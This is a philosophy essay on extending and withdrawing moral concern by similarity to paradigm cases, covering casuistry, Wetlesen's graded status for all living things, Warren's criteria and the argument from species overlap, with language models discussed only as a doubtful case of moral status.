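# Extending and retracting moral concern by similarity to paradigm cases

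## What are paradigm and peripheral cases of moral concern?

A being has moral status when agents owe duties to it directly, and not only because of what it means to others. Disputes about abortion, animal research and the care of the dying often depend on which beings have this status. Almost everyone grants it to healthy adult humans and denies it to rocks, but people agree far less about crabs, embryos or computer programs that hold a conversation. One long-standing proposal is to judge the doubtful cases by the agreed ones, extending concern to a being to the extent that it resembles them in the ways that matter. The same reasoning can also justify withdrawing concern when a resemblance proves weaker than people had thought.

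### Moral status and the agreed cases

Sebo (2022), in *Moral Circle Explosion*, introduces the idea by comparing a human being with a painting. Someone might have a moral duty not to destroy either, but the duties are owed to different parties. As DeGrazia and Millum (2021) explain in *Moral Status*, a vandal who ruins a painting wrongs the people who have a legitimate claim to it, not the painting, whereas someone who gratuitously harms a person wrongs that person. On their analysis, a being has moral status if and only if agents have obligations about how to treat it and have those obligations for its own sake. Such a being is a moral patient. It need not be able to act morally, since a newborn has no duties but others have duties to it.

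DeGrazia and Millum then add the condition that the being has interests, and they argue that only a being with a conscious point of view can have any. They may be right, but this condition excludes plants from the outset, so the two-part analysis is the safer starting point for an argument about plants.

Treating a being well does not show that it has moral status. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* cites Kant, who held that people should avoid cruelty to animals because it might dispose them to mistreat humans. If that were the only reason to avoid cruelty to a dog, the dog would have no moral status.

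A paradigm case is a being whose moral status, or lack of it, people agree on before they apply any theory. The usual example of a being with moral status is a healthy adult human, but people agree on others too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most non-philosophers also ascribe the highest degree of moral status, at least in principle, to infants and to people with severe cognitive impairments, provided they are capable of consciousness.

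Negative paradigms, the clear cases of things that don't warrant moral concern, matter as much as positive ones. Rocks are an example, as are fingernails, which anyone may cut up and throw away without giving a reason. Without such cases, a theory could fit every human being and still be absurd. All the people whose status nobody doubts have mass, but rocks do too, so having mass cannot be enough for moral concern. People don't fully agree on the negative cases, since some environmental philosophers ask whether mountains and landscapes matter for their own sake.

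Agreement about paradigm cases can change over time. Clarke and Savulescu (2021), in *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status*, point out that most ordinary members of slave-owning societies would have rejected the equal status of all adult humans, which hardly anyone in Western liberal societies now challenges. A paradigm case is therefore a firm starting point, but its firmness rests on current agreement rather than proof.

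### Five peripheral cases

A peripheral case is a being whose moral status is in doubt because it only partly resembles the paradigm cases. Five examples will recur.

- A crab has a nervous system and reacts to injury, but its body and nervous system are built very differently from a human's. Clarke and Savulescu estimate that most people ascribe some status to other primates and only a few ascribe any to crustaceans.
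- An early embryo is alive and human and may grow into an adult. It does not yet have a mind.
- An unresponsive patient is an adult who, after a brain injury, shows no outward sign of awareness. This patient was once a paradigm case.
- A plant grows, repairs damage, and can thrive or wither, without any nervous system.
- A language model is a computer program, trained on large amounts of text, that produces fluent writing, including writing about itself. It shares human speech and almost nothing of human biology.

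### Four sources of doubt

These beings are not all peripheral for the same reason, and what resolves one kind of doubt may not help with another.

Sometimes a case is hard because we don't know enough about the being. Suppose everyone agreed that what matters is phenomenal consciousness, which means having experiences, so that there is something it is like to be that being. The unresponsive patient would remain a hard case, because a patient who lies still may have no experience at all or may have experience they cannot express. Shepherd, in *Consciousness and Moral Status*, suggests that controversies over such patients, embryos and animals arguably depend on the moral significance of facts about consciousness. Open Philanthropy's *2017 Report on Consciousness and Moral Patienthood*, a wide survey from a grant-making organisation, concedes that, apart from what humans report about themselves,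 researchers barely know which kinds of evidence bear on which beings are conscious. The unresponsive patient cannot give such a report. Still, this is a familiar kind of doubt, and better evidence would reduce it.

No amount of evidence would settle whether a plant has moral status. People can agree that an oak is alive, that some conditions are good for its growth, and that it feels nothing, and still disagree about its status because they disagree about which properties are morally relevant, that is, which ones give a reason to ascribe moral status or to strengthen it. Wetlesen (1999), in *The Moral Status of Beings who are not Persons*, ascribes moral status to every individual living organism, including micro-organisms. DeGrazia and Millum confine it to sentient beings, those with the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Much of the argument over the embryo is also about which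 properties are morally relevant. Some philosophers hold that the potential to develop sophisticated thought confers status now. Others, following Joel Feinberg, reply that potential is not enough, just as a potential president of the United States has no claim to command the army.

The paradigm cases cannot settle on their own which properties matter, because the healthy adult human has nearly all the candidates at once. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Moral Considerability* (2022) surveys five theories that all include adult humans but disagree about why, and therefore about what else to include. Shepherd, in *The moral status of conscious subjects*, lists rival proposals that range from self-consciousness and intentional agency to the capacity to suffer and the genetic basis for moral agency. Each fits the adult human, but they differ on peripheral cases. An early embryo seems to have the genetic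 basis for moral agency but cannot suffer, while a crab that feels pain can suffer but lacks that genetic basis.

Even if the crab is sentient and sentience is what matters, there is also a doubt about degree, because its experiences might be few in kind and faint compared with a human's. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* notes that most of the properties philosophers propose come in degrees, so a theory has to justify both the property and the amount that suffices. A crab with a middling amount is a doubtful case until someone defends a threshold, the degree at which moral status or a higher level of it begins, or shows that none is needed.

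The last source of doubt is indeterminacy, the absence of any fact that settles whether a concept applies. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described two kinds of borderline case in *Persistent Questions*, the opening chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). Some are matters of degree, like the man with a fringe of hair who is neither clearly bald nor clearly not. Others lack one or more of the features that normally occur together in the standard case. Hart asks, for example, whether a game played without a queen is still chess, and a complete account of the game would not obviously settle the question.

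A language model may be the same sort of case. In humans, talk of being in pain usually goes with a body that can be damaged, the feeling of pain, and efforts to make it stop. The model can produce the talk without the body. People formed concepts such as "having interests" by dealing with creatures in which these things come together, so perhaps those concepts have no settled application to the model. One objection to the comparison with chess is that convention can leave open whether a game counts as chess, but whether something hurts does not seem to be a matter of convention. Anyone who thinks there is always a fact about whether a being has experiences will say that the language model, like the unresponsive patient, is a case of ignorance, and that there is something to discover. If the concept is indeterminate, people can only decide how to extend it.

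### Treating like cases alike

Arguments from agreed cases to doubtful ones rely on a consistency requirement that Wetlesen calls the principle of formal equality. Under this principle, cases must be treated similarly unless there is a relevant difference between them. Someone who grants moral status to a dog but not to a crab must be able to name a relevant property that the dog has, or has enough of, and the crab does not.

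If rationality is necessary for moral status, a being without it has none. If rationality is only sufficient, a being without it may still qualify through another property, so to exclude that being, one must show that it lacks every other sufficient property too. For example, the view that only rational beings count includes rational aliens and, as 1000-Word Philosophy observes, excludes infants. The view that all rational beings count also includes the aliens but leaves open whether infants count.

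The principle requires anyone who cites a difference to apply it wherever it occurs, even when the result is unwelcome. But it cannot decide a case until someone has settled which similarities are relevant, because any two things are alike in some respects and different in others. A crab has a nervous system, as a human does, but a different number of legs. The principle alone does not establish that the first fact might matter and the second does not.

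Defenders of slavery could consistently accept formal equality. Aristotle, as Clarke and Savulescu recount, argued that some people were slaves by nature because they lacked the capacities for significant deliberation and foresight. The argument has the right form, since it matches a difference in treatment with a supposed difference in capacity. It fails because the people said to be natural slaves did not lack those capacities and because, as most readers would now add, a lack of foresight would not have justified enslaving them. The first failing is descriptive and the second normative, and Wetlesen for this reason separates the question of what properties a being has from the question of whether those properties are reasons for treating it differently.

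Bernard Williams proposed testing an alleged reason for favouring someone by asking what it has to do with the matter. He thought that "he's white" fails the test and "it's a human being" passes. Clarke and Savulescu answer that the second reason may seem compelling to us only because we belong to the group it favours, much as the first seems compelling to white supremacists. Williams and his critics can all endorse the principle of formal equality, so the principle by itself does not settle their dispute.

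### Three ways to proceed

Relevance must therefore come from somewhere else. One approach is to defend a general criterion and apply it to cases. DeGrazia and Millum argue that all and only sentient beings have moral status, then compare animals with humans to work out which are sentient. Fish with a noxious chemical on their lips behave as if in pain, and do so less after a dose of morphine, much as a human would. In this argument, the resemblance is evidence that fish can feel pain, but it isn't the reason they matter. A creature that suffered would have moral status even if it resembled us in no other way.

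However, criteria for moral status usually depend on judgments about cases. To show that personhood is not necessary for moral status, DeGrazia and Millum imagine someone beating a wild bird to death where nobody will ever find out. The act is plainly wrong, but the bird has no owner who could be wronged, and it is not a person in their sense, a being with some understanding of its own life story. They conclude that the bird itself has moral status.

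Casuistry is a method of reasoning from agreed cases to doubtful ones by comparing them. Wetlesen adopts it because people are commonly surer of how to judge particular cases than of how to justify their judgements. A casuist may reason directly from one case to the next, or may derive a norm from several cases and apply it to a new one. Wetlesen starts from ourselves and extends moral status to others by relevant similarity, so on his view how much status a non-person has depends partly on its resemblance to persons.

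The remaining approach is to ask what is valuable in a life and then look for the beings whose lives contain it, without starting from a criterion of membership or a list of members. Shepherd calls this "value-first" and prefers it because he doubts that the healthy adult human should be the starting model. It is hard to separate from the use of a general criterion, since a criterion may itself rest on an account of value, and Shepherd counts DeGrazia among those who seem to work as he does. The approaches differ most clearly when a theory conflicts with a confident judgement about a case. A casuist will usually keep the judgement and revise the theory, while someone who starts from value is readier to give up the judgement, even when it concerns the special standing of human beings.

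### Membership and weight

People extend moral concern to a being when they start treating it as a moral patient or give its interests more weight, and they retract concern when they do the reverse. Extension and retraction describe what people do, whereas moral status concerns what they owe, so either change can be a mistake. A cook who begins to stun crabs before boiling them, for the crabs' sake, has changed their membership by treating them as moral patients. If she later goes to much more trouble to spare them the same pain, only their weight has increased.

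*Moral circles* (MichaelA 2020), an essay for the research group Convergence Analysis, distinguishes several reasons for giving a being less moral weight. A person may think that an ant is capable of less welfare than a cow. She may think that equal amounts of welfare matter less in one being than in another, which is a claim about moral status proper. Or she may be less sure that the being counts at all. For example, she may be certain that human welfare matters but think there is only a 25 per cent chance that the welfare of digital minds does. Different findings bear on these reasons. New evidence that a digital mind has experiences would raise the 25 per cent estimate, but it would not affect the claim that equal amounts of welfare matter less in one being than in another.

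A choice between two beings is a poor guide to their moral status. Peter Singer and Jeff McMahan both hold, on different grounds, that death is much less bad for most animals than for an ordinary adult human. On either view, a rescuer has a stronger reason to save the human than to save a rabbit, because the human stands to lose more. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the two could still have exactly the same moral status.

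## How can concern be extended step by step from a paradigm case?

Casuistry compares doubtful cases with agreed ones, but many people know the word only to mean quibbling. Jonsen and Toulmin (1988) tried to restore the method's reputation in *The Abuse of Casuistry*. A decade later, Wetlesen used it to extend moral status from human beings all the way to micro-organisms.

### How casuistry works

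Jonsen and Toulmin trace casuistry from antiquity to its peak in the sixteenth and early seventeenth centuries, after which it fell into disrepute. They hold that people understand morality chiefly by recognising typical examples of cruelty, kindness or fairness, which even a small child can identify. In *Casuistry as methodology in clinical ethics*, Jonsen (1991) later worked out the procedure for hospital cases. He defines a paradigm case as one in which the circumstances are clear, the relevant rule is unambiguous and almost everyone finds the rebuttals weak.

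The casuist then orders other cases by their distance from the paradigm. Tallmon (2001), in *Casuistry*, recounts Jonsen's example of withdrawing life support. Doctors have no duty to treat a patient who is dead by brain criteria, so that case comes first. Patients in a persistent vegetative state come next, followed by patients with diminished mental capacity. Agreement is widest on the first case and shrinks with each later one.

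The paradigm creates a presumption, a conclusion that stands until someone gives a good enough reason against it. In the hospital example, the presumption is that treatment may stop, and one possible rebuttal is that a vegetative patient is still alive. Disputes about moral status can take the same form. Suppose everyone agrees that a dog has moral status because it can suffer. A crab that shows signs of suffering then has a presumptive claim to moral status too. An opponent can answer that the signs are misleading, or that some other difference between the crab and the dog cancels the reason for giving the crab moral status.

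Jonsen and Toulmin, whom Tallmon quotes, compare a good moral argument to a rope, which gets its strength from many strands, rather than a chain. Arguments that extend concern can easily become chains. Even if a dog resembles a human, a fish resembles a dog, and a crab resembles a fish, the crab may resemble the human very little. A careful casuist therefore compares each new case directly with the paradigm.

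Jonsen and Toulmin came to the method partly through their work with a United States commission on research with human subjects. Its eleven commissioners largely agreed about particular cases but disagreed when they turned to principles. Braunack-Mayer (2001), in *Casuistry as bioethical method*, objects that this was a select group of experts, described by two people who took part. She interviewed 15 general practitioners in South Australia, discarded two poor recordings, and found that the doctors did compare cases but often had no clear paradigm. Without a clear paradigm, a person can only compare doubtful cases with each other.

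Even when the paradigms are clear, the outcome can depend on which one someone chooses. Concern for a language model may seem natural if they compare the model with a human conversation partner, but absurd if they compare it with a tape recorder playing back a cry of pain. Strong's *Critiques of casuistry and why they are mistaken* answers this objection by comparing each case with at least two paradigms. That makes a one-sided choice less likely, though someone still has to judge which resemblance is stronger.

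### Justification to an audience

Wetlesen defends his position from "weak cognitivism", the view that people can have better or worse reasons for a moral claim. He leaves open whether the claim is also true, and he doesn't claim to prove a moral truth. His view falls between strong cognitivism and noncognitivism. Strong cognitivists think that moral statements can be true and that people can know them to be true, much as with descriptions of the world. Noncognitivists think that moral statements only express or arouse feelings, or express decisions.

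An argument of this kind uses opinions that its audience already accepts to support a new conclusion. The audience might be everyone who could join an open discussion (the universal audience), a particular community, or a single person reflecting on their own commitments. Wetlesen appeals to the universal audience when he argues about moral agents and to the reflecting individual when he argues about animals and plants. Fewer people therefore have reason to accept his conclusion about plants than his conclusion about moral agents.

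He admits that his view of plants has very little consensus behind it and that claiming universal validity for it would be speculative. But he notes that people generally accepted slavery 150 years before he wrote, and he thinks opinion about other living things may be changing in a similar way. The comparison is only partly encouraging, because enslaved people could state their own objections, which any open discussion would have had to answer, and plants cannot.

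### From participants to persons

The argument begins with the people discussing the question, including the reader of the article. They all give and answer reasons. Wetlesen explains why this matters through discourse ethics, a theory associated with Karl-Otto Apel and Jürgen Habermas. On this theory, a norm is valid only if everyone in an open discussion could accept it because of reasons rather than power or deception. If some participants proposed to deny the others moral status, the others would object and there would be no consensus, so each participant in effect has a veto.

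The veto also supports equality. Participants might agree to a hierarchy for some purpose, such as running a hospital, but they must agree to it as equals before anyone has a rank. But a veto can block inclusion as well as exclusion, because a participant who refuses to recognise the others as equals also prevents consensus. Wetlesen can reply that a bare refusal is not a reason, and that participants must accept a claim unless they can refute it. The result then depends on who bears the burden of proof as well as on the veto.

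The next step extends moral status to all moral agents. Someone who claims that a norm is valid must be ready to defend it against serious objections from anyone, including people not yet born. Wetlesen concludes that the claimant already recognises every possible participant in such a discussion as an equal. Participants need language to understand the question, reason to assess the answers, and free will to decide between them. These are also the traditional conditions of moral agency, so every moral agent is a possible participant.

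This step is most convincing as an account of who deserves to be heard. A critic might grant every agent a right to be heard and still ask why that implies a right not to be killed. Killing an opponent is one way of using power to win an argument, but that explains only why people shouldn't kill each other over arguments.

Infants cannot take part in discussion, so to include them Wetlesen borrows a distinction between capabilities and abilities from the philosopher Jens Saugstad's reading of Kant. Moral persons have the capabilities of reason, free will and language, and moral agents are the persons who can also exercise them. Someone under general anaesthetic cannot deliberate, but nobody thinks they have lost the capability. Infants therefore share with agents the capability for moral agency. This similarity is relevant because, on this view, the capability gives agents their status, and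 infants already have it rather than merely being likely to acquire it. Wetlesen ascribes full and equal status to infants and late foetuses on this basis. He also uses the distinction to rebut the argument from species overlap, according to which any capacity used to exclude animals also excludes some humans.

The distinction is harder to apply to people who are not expected to recover or develop. A patient with severe brain damage may have lost the capability itself. Wetlesen proposes giving such patients the benefit of the doubt, which he concedes is somewhat ad hoc. He says only that the capability might conceivably be present in people who have never been able to act as agents and never will be. If nothing could ever reveal a capability, it is hard to say how having it differs from lacking it. Equal status for these people then depends on a charitable assumption, even though most people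 are surer of that equal status than of any theory about capabilities.

### From persons to all living things

The argument so far has relied on rational agency. Wetlesen grants that only persons may have *equal* status, but he points out that other beings could still have some status. Jains and many Buddhists have rejected the idea that only persons count for millennia. Animals and plants might therefore qualify through some other property they share with persons.

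Self-conscious animals come next. Like persons, they are what the philosopher Tom Regan calls subjects of a life, with traits that include beliefs, desires, memories and a sense of their own future. Regan applies the description to normal mammals at least a year old, and possibly to other animals such as birds. Wetlesen suggests dropping the age limit, because younger animals may have capabilities they cannot yet use.

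Wetlesen then turns to animals that are sentient but perhaps not self-conscious, a group that may include fish and many invertebrates. They share sentience with persons. He thinks humans share many basic emotions with other animals because those emotions help any moving creature find food, escape predators and reproduce.

The last step extends concern to all living things, including plants and micro-organisms. The shared property is striving, an organism's tendency to maintain itself. Following the philosopher Paul Taylor, Wetlesen describes each organism as a goal-directed system with a good of its own. For example, drought is bad for an oak.

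Wetlesen uses Christine Korsgaard's theory of obligation to explain why these similarities matter. Korsgaard holds that people test their impulses against their practical identity, the conception of themselves formed through earlier choices and commitments. Wetlesen draws two conditions from this. A person must endorse a property as part of who they are, and another being must have the same property. The person then has a good reason to extend moral status to that being. For example, someone who regards her capacity for pain as part of herself, and who learns that crabs feel pain, has a reason to treat crabs as moral patients.

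Wetlesen also argues that people should identify with more than their rational side. In his view, someone who identifies only with reason, language and will has an incomplete picture of what a human being is, and loses touch with the feelings and bodily striving that humans share with other creatures.

### Does relevance depend on self-image?

Wetlesen accepts that whether someone has this reason depends on the kind of person they wish to be. This makes his test of relevance both too generous and too strict. A nationalist may see his nationality as central to who he is, and his compatriots share it, so it would give him a ground for ascribing moral status to them. An ascetic who thinks of his body as a mere vehicle would have no such reason to care about a dog's pain, even though his view of his body doesn't change how much the dog suffers.

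Wetlesen could say that the ascetic misunderstands human nature. But a property isn't relevant just because it belongs in an accurate self-description, since that description would also include mass and fingernails.

A better defence would appeal to what people can hardly avoid endorsing. Almost anyone who touches a hot stove treats the pain as a reason to pull away, whatever they think about their body. If they do so because of how the pain feels, then to be consistent they must treat a crab's pain as a reason too. The same defence is much weaker for plants. People value the healing of their own wounds, but perhaps only because it lets them go on living and feeling. One test is to imagine a body that keeps itself alive but will never be conscious again. People disagree about whether its self-maintenance has any value for its own sake, so the step to plants lacks the agreed starting point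 that a casuist needs.

On Korsgaard's theory, a gardener could have a duty to a tree even if the duty binds her because felling the tree would betray her idea of who she is. The source of a duty can differ from its object. A promise binds someone because she made it, yet she owes its fulfilment to the person who received it. This distinction could answer the worry that Korsgaard's theory turns duties to plants into duties to oneself, making the tree incidental, as the dog seems to be in Kant's argument against cruelty.

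### Grading by self-determination

Paul Taylor and Albert Schweitzer gave all living things equal value. Wetlesen finds this hard to reconcile with the fact that people must destroy other organisms to eat. He therefore redescribes striving as a biological kind of self-determination and proposes that an organism's "inherent value", his term for the value that goes with moral status, is proportional to how closely its self-determination resembles a moral agent's rational self-determination. In his view, the strength of people's duties to the organism is proportional to that value.

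On this rule, self-conscious animals rank almost as high as persons. Animals that are only sentient rank lower, and plants and micro-organisms lower still, though never at zero. When people cannot avoid doing harm, they should do as little as possible. Wetlesen infers that, other things being equal, they have a duty to eat plants instead of animals.

A proportional rule requires a scale, but Wetlesen gives only a ranking with a few broad levels, and he doubts whether anyone should even try to grade reptiles, fish and invertebrates. A ranking is enough to choose between harming one hen and harming one lettuce, but not between harming one hen and harming ten thousand lettuces. Yet Wetlesen tells people to consider how many organisms an action affects, along with the probability of harm and whether it threatens vital interests.

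The rule also assumes that a plant's striving and a person's choice are degrees of the same thing. Korsgaard's theory of obligation depends on a moral agent's power to notice an inclination, ask whether it is a good reason to act, and refuse to follow it. As far as anyone knows, a seedling bending towards the light doesn't have this power to any degree.

The seedling and the agent are alike in a more modest way, since in both, internal organisation helps to determine what happens, and some outcomes are failures for the organism. A pebble rolling downhill has no such organisation and cannot fail at anything. This resemblance is more than verbal and helps to explain how someone could harm a tree, but it does not show that the tree has a faint form of choice.

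Wetlesen discusses Mary Anne Warren's objection that complex machines can also be goal-directed, yet people do not ascribe moral status to them. She allows that a machine might count as an artificial form of life if it could perform the typical functions of organisms, or if it were sentient or self-aware. Wetlesen associates striving with self-organisation and self-reproduction, which ordinary machines lack. But reproduction is a poor candidate for a morally relevant property, since a mule does not matter less than a fertile horse because it is sterile.

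Self-determination is a poor measure of sentience too. If a crab's pain matters, it matters because of how it feels, not because it makes the crab more like a deliberating agent. An injury could paralyse an animal, and so reduce its control over its life, without reducing its pain. Wetlesen could reply that the animal keeps the capability for self-determination and has lost only the ability to exercise it. Even so, his rule would wrongly explain the importance of the animal's pain by that capability rather than by how the pain feels.

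Using human agents as the standard also invites the charge of anthropocentrism. Wetlesen replies that an anthropocentric view limits moral status to humans, whereas he ascribes it to every living organism. Species membership is not his standard either, since a rational alien would rank equally with human persons. He agrees that moral argument began in human culture, but he prefers to call it "anthropogenic", which describes its origin rather than whom it favours. His reply answers the charge about who has moral status, but it is less successful on how much weight each being receives, because a creature with a rich life very unlike a human one could rank low merely for being different.

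### Warren's seven criteria

In *Moral Status*, Warren (1997) argues that no property can be the only criterion for moral status. She proposes seven principles, each with its own ground.

| Ground of moral status | Warren's principle | Wetlesen's response |
|---|---|---|
| Life, understood as goal-directed striving | Respect for Life | Agrees, but thinks striving gives it a firmer basis than she does |
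| Sentience | Anti-Cruelty | Agrees that it raises a being's status |
| Moral agency | Agent's Rights | Agrees, and extends equality to all moral persons |
| Membership of a human community | Human Rights | Unnecessary if all persons have the capability for agency |
| Membership of an ecosystem | Ecological | May strengthen duties without raising status |
| Membership of a community of humans and domestic animals | Interspecific | May create special duties without raising status |
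| Other people's ascription of status | Transitivity of Respect | Unnecessary, because respect for those people is enough |

The last four grounds are about a being's relations to others. Suppose two dogs are alike in every internal respect, but one is a family pet and the other is a stray. Under the Interspecific Principle, the pet may have stronger moral status. Wetlesen would say that the dogs have equal status and that the family has extra duties to its pet. His account is more plausible here, because a dog's suffering doesn't matter less for its own sake when the dog loses its home.

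Warren's use of relations is more helpful for people with profound cognitive impairments. Her Human Rights Principle gives sentient members of human communities the same basic rights as moral agents, so nobody has to assume that these people have a hidden capacity for agency. But the principle applies only to acknowledged members, and communities often refuse to acknowledge the people in greatest danger.

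Warren also uses a different method, reflective equilibrium, adjusting principles and judgements about cases until they fit together (Lovering 2004, *Mary Anne Warren on “Full” Moral Status*). Wetlesen objects that she begins with the most disputed beings and works towards moral agents, which leaves it unclear how she grades status. But her several grounds have an advantage over his single scale, because she can treat sentience as important without first turning it into a degree of self-determination.

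### Why are persons equal and other beings graded?

Wetlesen and Warren both grade animals while treating persons as equals. Lovering states the principle behind Warren's version precisely. A being's moral status rises in proportion to its morally relevant properties until they reach a threshold, above which further increases make no difference. If *p* is the degree to which a being has these properties and *T* is the threshold, its status is *k* × min(*p*, *T*), where *k* is a constant. A mouse falls below *T*. Two adults of unequal reasoning ability are both above it, so they have the same status.

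Warren defends the threshold partly on pragmatic grounds, because few people could hope to live well without the rights that full moral status brings. Lovering objects that this conflicts with Warren's own definition of moral status, which says that benefiting others is not enough to give a being that status. He adds that a racist could argue in the same way that only white people should have full status, because this would help them flourish.

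Warren might reply that pragmatic reasons cannot override what a being's own properties require. Lovering considers this reply, which would block the racist's argument because people of every race are moral agents. But if a being's own properties have priority, and people have them in different degrees, Warren needs a reason based on those properties for ignoring differences above the threshold.

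Wetlesen defends equality without appealing to its benefits. He argues partly from the veto that each participant has, but infants cannot use one. He also argues that personhood is all-or-nothing, since a being either has the capability for moral agency or lacks it. This argument covers infants, but it shows only that persons are alike in one respect. For other organisms, he measures degrees of self-determination, and people also differ in how far they can govern their own lives. He needs to explain why such differences affect the status of animals but not of people. He could say that ranking people has led to terrible abuses, but that would be a pragmatic reason like the one Lovering criticises in Warren.

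## What do humans who lack the usual capacities show about animals?

Wetlesen and Warren both struggle most with people whose disabilities prevent them from ever reasoning about how to act. These people are also central to one of the best-known arguments for giving animals more weight. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status*, there is broad agreement that scientists may do harmful research on primates if it could contribute significantly to human health, but not on a person with a severe cognitive disability, even one who is no better able than the primate to understand the research or consent to it. Anyone who accepts both rules needs to find a difference between the person and the primate that justifies treating them differently.

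### Two forms of the argument

Many people would name a capacity, such as language or moral reasoning. The argument from species overlap is a reply to them. Its reductio form starts from their claim and derives a result they will reject. Let C be whichever capacity they name.

1. Suppose that people may discount a being's interests because it lacks C.
2. Some humans lack C.
3. Then people may discount those humans' interests.
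4. But they may not.
5. So the lack of C does not entitle people to discount a being's interests.

*The argument from species overlap*, published by the advocacy organisation Animal Ethics, sets out the first three steps and describes the second as irrefutable. Infants cannot reason about morality, and some adults never could. An easier test, such as the ability to recognise a carer, would include more humans but also many dogs. The conclusion removes only one reason for ranking animals below humans, and animals might lack something else that matters.

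The consistency form goes further.

1. Two beings deserve the same consideration unless they differ in a morally relevant property.
2. Some humans and some animals do not differ in any morally relevant property.
3. So those humans and those animals deserve the same consideration.

The first premise is the principle of formal equality. Most of the dispute is about the second premise, which is false if belonging to the human species, or being related to other humans, is itself morally relevant.

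Tom Regan and Peter Singer both support the second premise with a positive account of what matters. In *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983), Regan argues that it would be arbitrary to say that moral agents have inherent value but infants and others who cannot act morally do not. He thinks they share the feature of being subjects of a life. Many animals are also subjects of a life, so he concludes that they have the same inherent value and the same right not to be used as mere resources.

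In *Animal Liberation* (1975), Singer relies on equal consideration of interests, the principle that similar interests count equally whoever has them. He holds that sentience is enough for a being to have interests, so a pig's pain counts as much as an equally intense and lasting pain in a child. He asks experimenters whether they would use an orphaned human infant instead of an animal. If they would refuse, even though the animal is at least as aware as the infant of what is happening to it, he concludes that they are favouring their own species. Regan would forbid a harmful experiment even if it helped a great many others, whereas Singer would have to weigh the benefits.

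### Fred's basement

*Puppies, Pigs, and People* (Norcross 2004) begins by comparing puppies with factory-farmed animals. Norcross imagines a man named Fred who has lost the ability to enjoy chocolate after a head injury. Fred can restore it only with a hormone that puppies produce when they suffer for a long time, so he keeps 26 of them in small cages in his basement, mutilates them without anaesthetic and kills them after 26 weeks. Each puppy gives him a week of chocolate. Almost everyone condemns Fred. Norcross argues that people who knowingly buy factory-farmed meat are doing something similar, since most of them would be just as healthy without it and gain only a pleasant taste.

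Norcross then looks for a difference that would excuse them. Fred hurts the puppies himself, but he would be no less guilty if he hired someone else to do it. Norcross also rejects the excuse that a single shopper is too insignificant to affect a large industry. He supposes, for illustration, that producers respond only when 10,000 people give up chicken, and that each of them used to eat 25 birds a year. One person then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of sparing 250,000 birds a year, so the expected number spared is 25 a year, the same as if producers responded to every customer.

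Norcross responds to the suggestion that puppies matter more than farm animals because they are cleverer or more loyal. He doubts that puppies are cleverer than pigs, and adds that nobody would forgive Fred for choosing especially stupid and disloyal puppies. This is the argument from species overlap again, with puppies in place of humans.

### Raising the animals or lowering the humans

Norcross argues that torturing puppies to enjoy a taste is wrong, and that if it is, so is supporting factory farming. But someone who is certain that supporting factory farming is acceptable can accept the second claim and conclude instead that torturing the puppies is not wrong. Norcross calls this "the Texan's modus tollens", after the rule of logic that lets people reject a claim by rejecting what follows from it. Some of his audiences have answered him this way, explaining their reluctance to hurt puppies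 as mere sentiment.

Here too, if a pig and a severely disabled person deserve the same consideration, people could become consistent by treating the pig better or by treating the person worse. The philosopher R. G. Frey took the second possibility seriously. Horta (2010) explains in *El fracaso de las respuestas al argumento de la superposición de especies* that Frey thought richer experience makes a life more valuable, and knew of no reason to believe that every human life, however poor in quality, is more valuable than every animal life. Horta considers this position fully consistent, and says critics can object to it only by rejecting Frey's criteria.

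Ruling out Frey's position requires the fourth step of the reductio, that people may not discount the interests of these humans. Many philosophers treat this step as a fixed point. Benjamin Curtis and Simo Vehmas defend doing so by adapting G. E. Moore's reply to sceptics. Moore was surer that he had hands than of any argument against the existence of the external world, and Curtis and Vehmas are surer that all humans are morally equal than of any argument to the contrary.

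However, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they are also sure that humans are morally superior to other animals. Someone who holds both beliefs fixed has no reason to raise the status of animals, and can instead say that there must be a relevant difference that nobody has identified yet. An animal advocate who treats a belief as fixed therefore has to explain why her opponents can't do the same. She might say that people have examined their beliefs about other humans far more carefully than their beliefs about pigs. Singer gives such convictions no special authority, and Jeff McMahan thinks that even firm ones need critical scrutiny.

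Norcross argues that the ability to reason about morality explains why someone has duties and can deserve blame, so it is relevant to whether a being is a moral agent. He sees no reason why it should make a being's suffering count for more. If he is right, an inability to reason does not justify discounting the pain of a disabled person or a pig, and this follows without comparing the two. The comparison can still show people that they do not believe their own criterion, but the reason for rejecting it is the distinction between moral agents and moral patients.

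Raising the moral status of animals to match that of humans with similar capacities also has limits. McMahan considers an infant with anencephaly, who is born without most of the brain and, he assumes, without any capacity for consciousness. If killing this infant is seriously wrong, consistency seems to imply that killing an animal with no capacity for consciousness is seriously wrong too. He finds that conclusion unacceptable. He recommends revising our beliefs about both animals and these humans to bring them closer together, with larger changes to our beliefs about animals. Singer also revises both, giving more weight to animal suffering but basing the strongest claim to continued life on a being's awareness of itself over time, which infants and some disabled people lack.

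### Kinds, capabilities and possible persons

Carl Cohen, a defender of animal research, argues that humans are a kind of being whose nature is moral, and that disabled humans keep that nature even when they cannot exercise it. He therefore denies that each human must pass a test of moral judgement. A New York court reasoned similarly in 2014 when it refused to recognise a chimpanzee's right to freedom from unlawful detention. According to Bauer and Svolba in *Justice at the Margins*, the court relied on the fact that humans, taken collectively, can bear legal responsibilities.

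Norcross replies with an imagined trial in the afterlife. Saint Peter sends the innocent Gandhi to hell because the other four male defendants are guilty, and sends a guilty woman to heaven because the other four women are innocent. The absurdity of these verdicts is a good answer to anyone who judges individuals by the average of their group. But Cohen's supporters need not mean an average. They can say that reason would remain characteristic of humans even if most humans lost it, as sight is characteristic of eagles even when disease has blinded many of them. McMahan's objection applies to this version too, because he doubts that the nature of some individuals can determine how people should treat others who lack the attribute.

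Wetlesen, following Saugstad, ascribes an unused capability to infants and disabled people. If they have it, they do not lack C, and the second step of the reductio is false. But we might never find evidence of such a capability. The philosopher Matthew Liao proposes the genetic basis for moral agency as the criterion, which scientists could in principle detect. His criterion includes people who have lost their abilities and many who never developed them. It also includes almost all human embryos, and it requires a line between genomes that contain this basis and genomes that don't. Liao would also need to explain why the biological basis of a capacity matters in someone who will never have the capacity.

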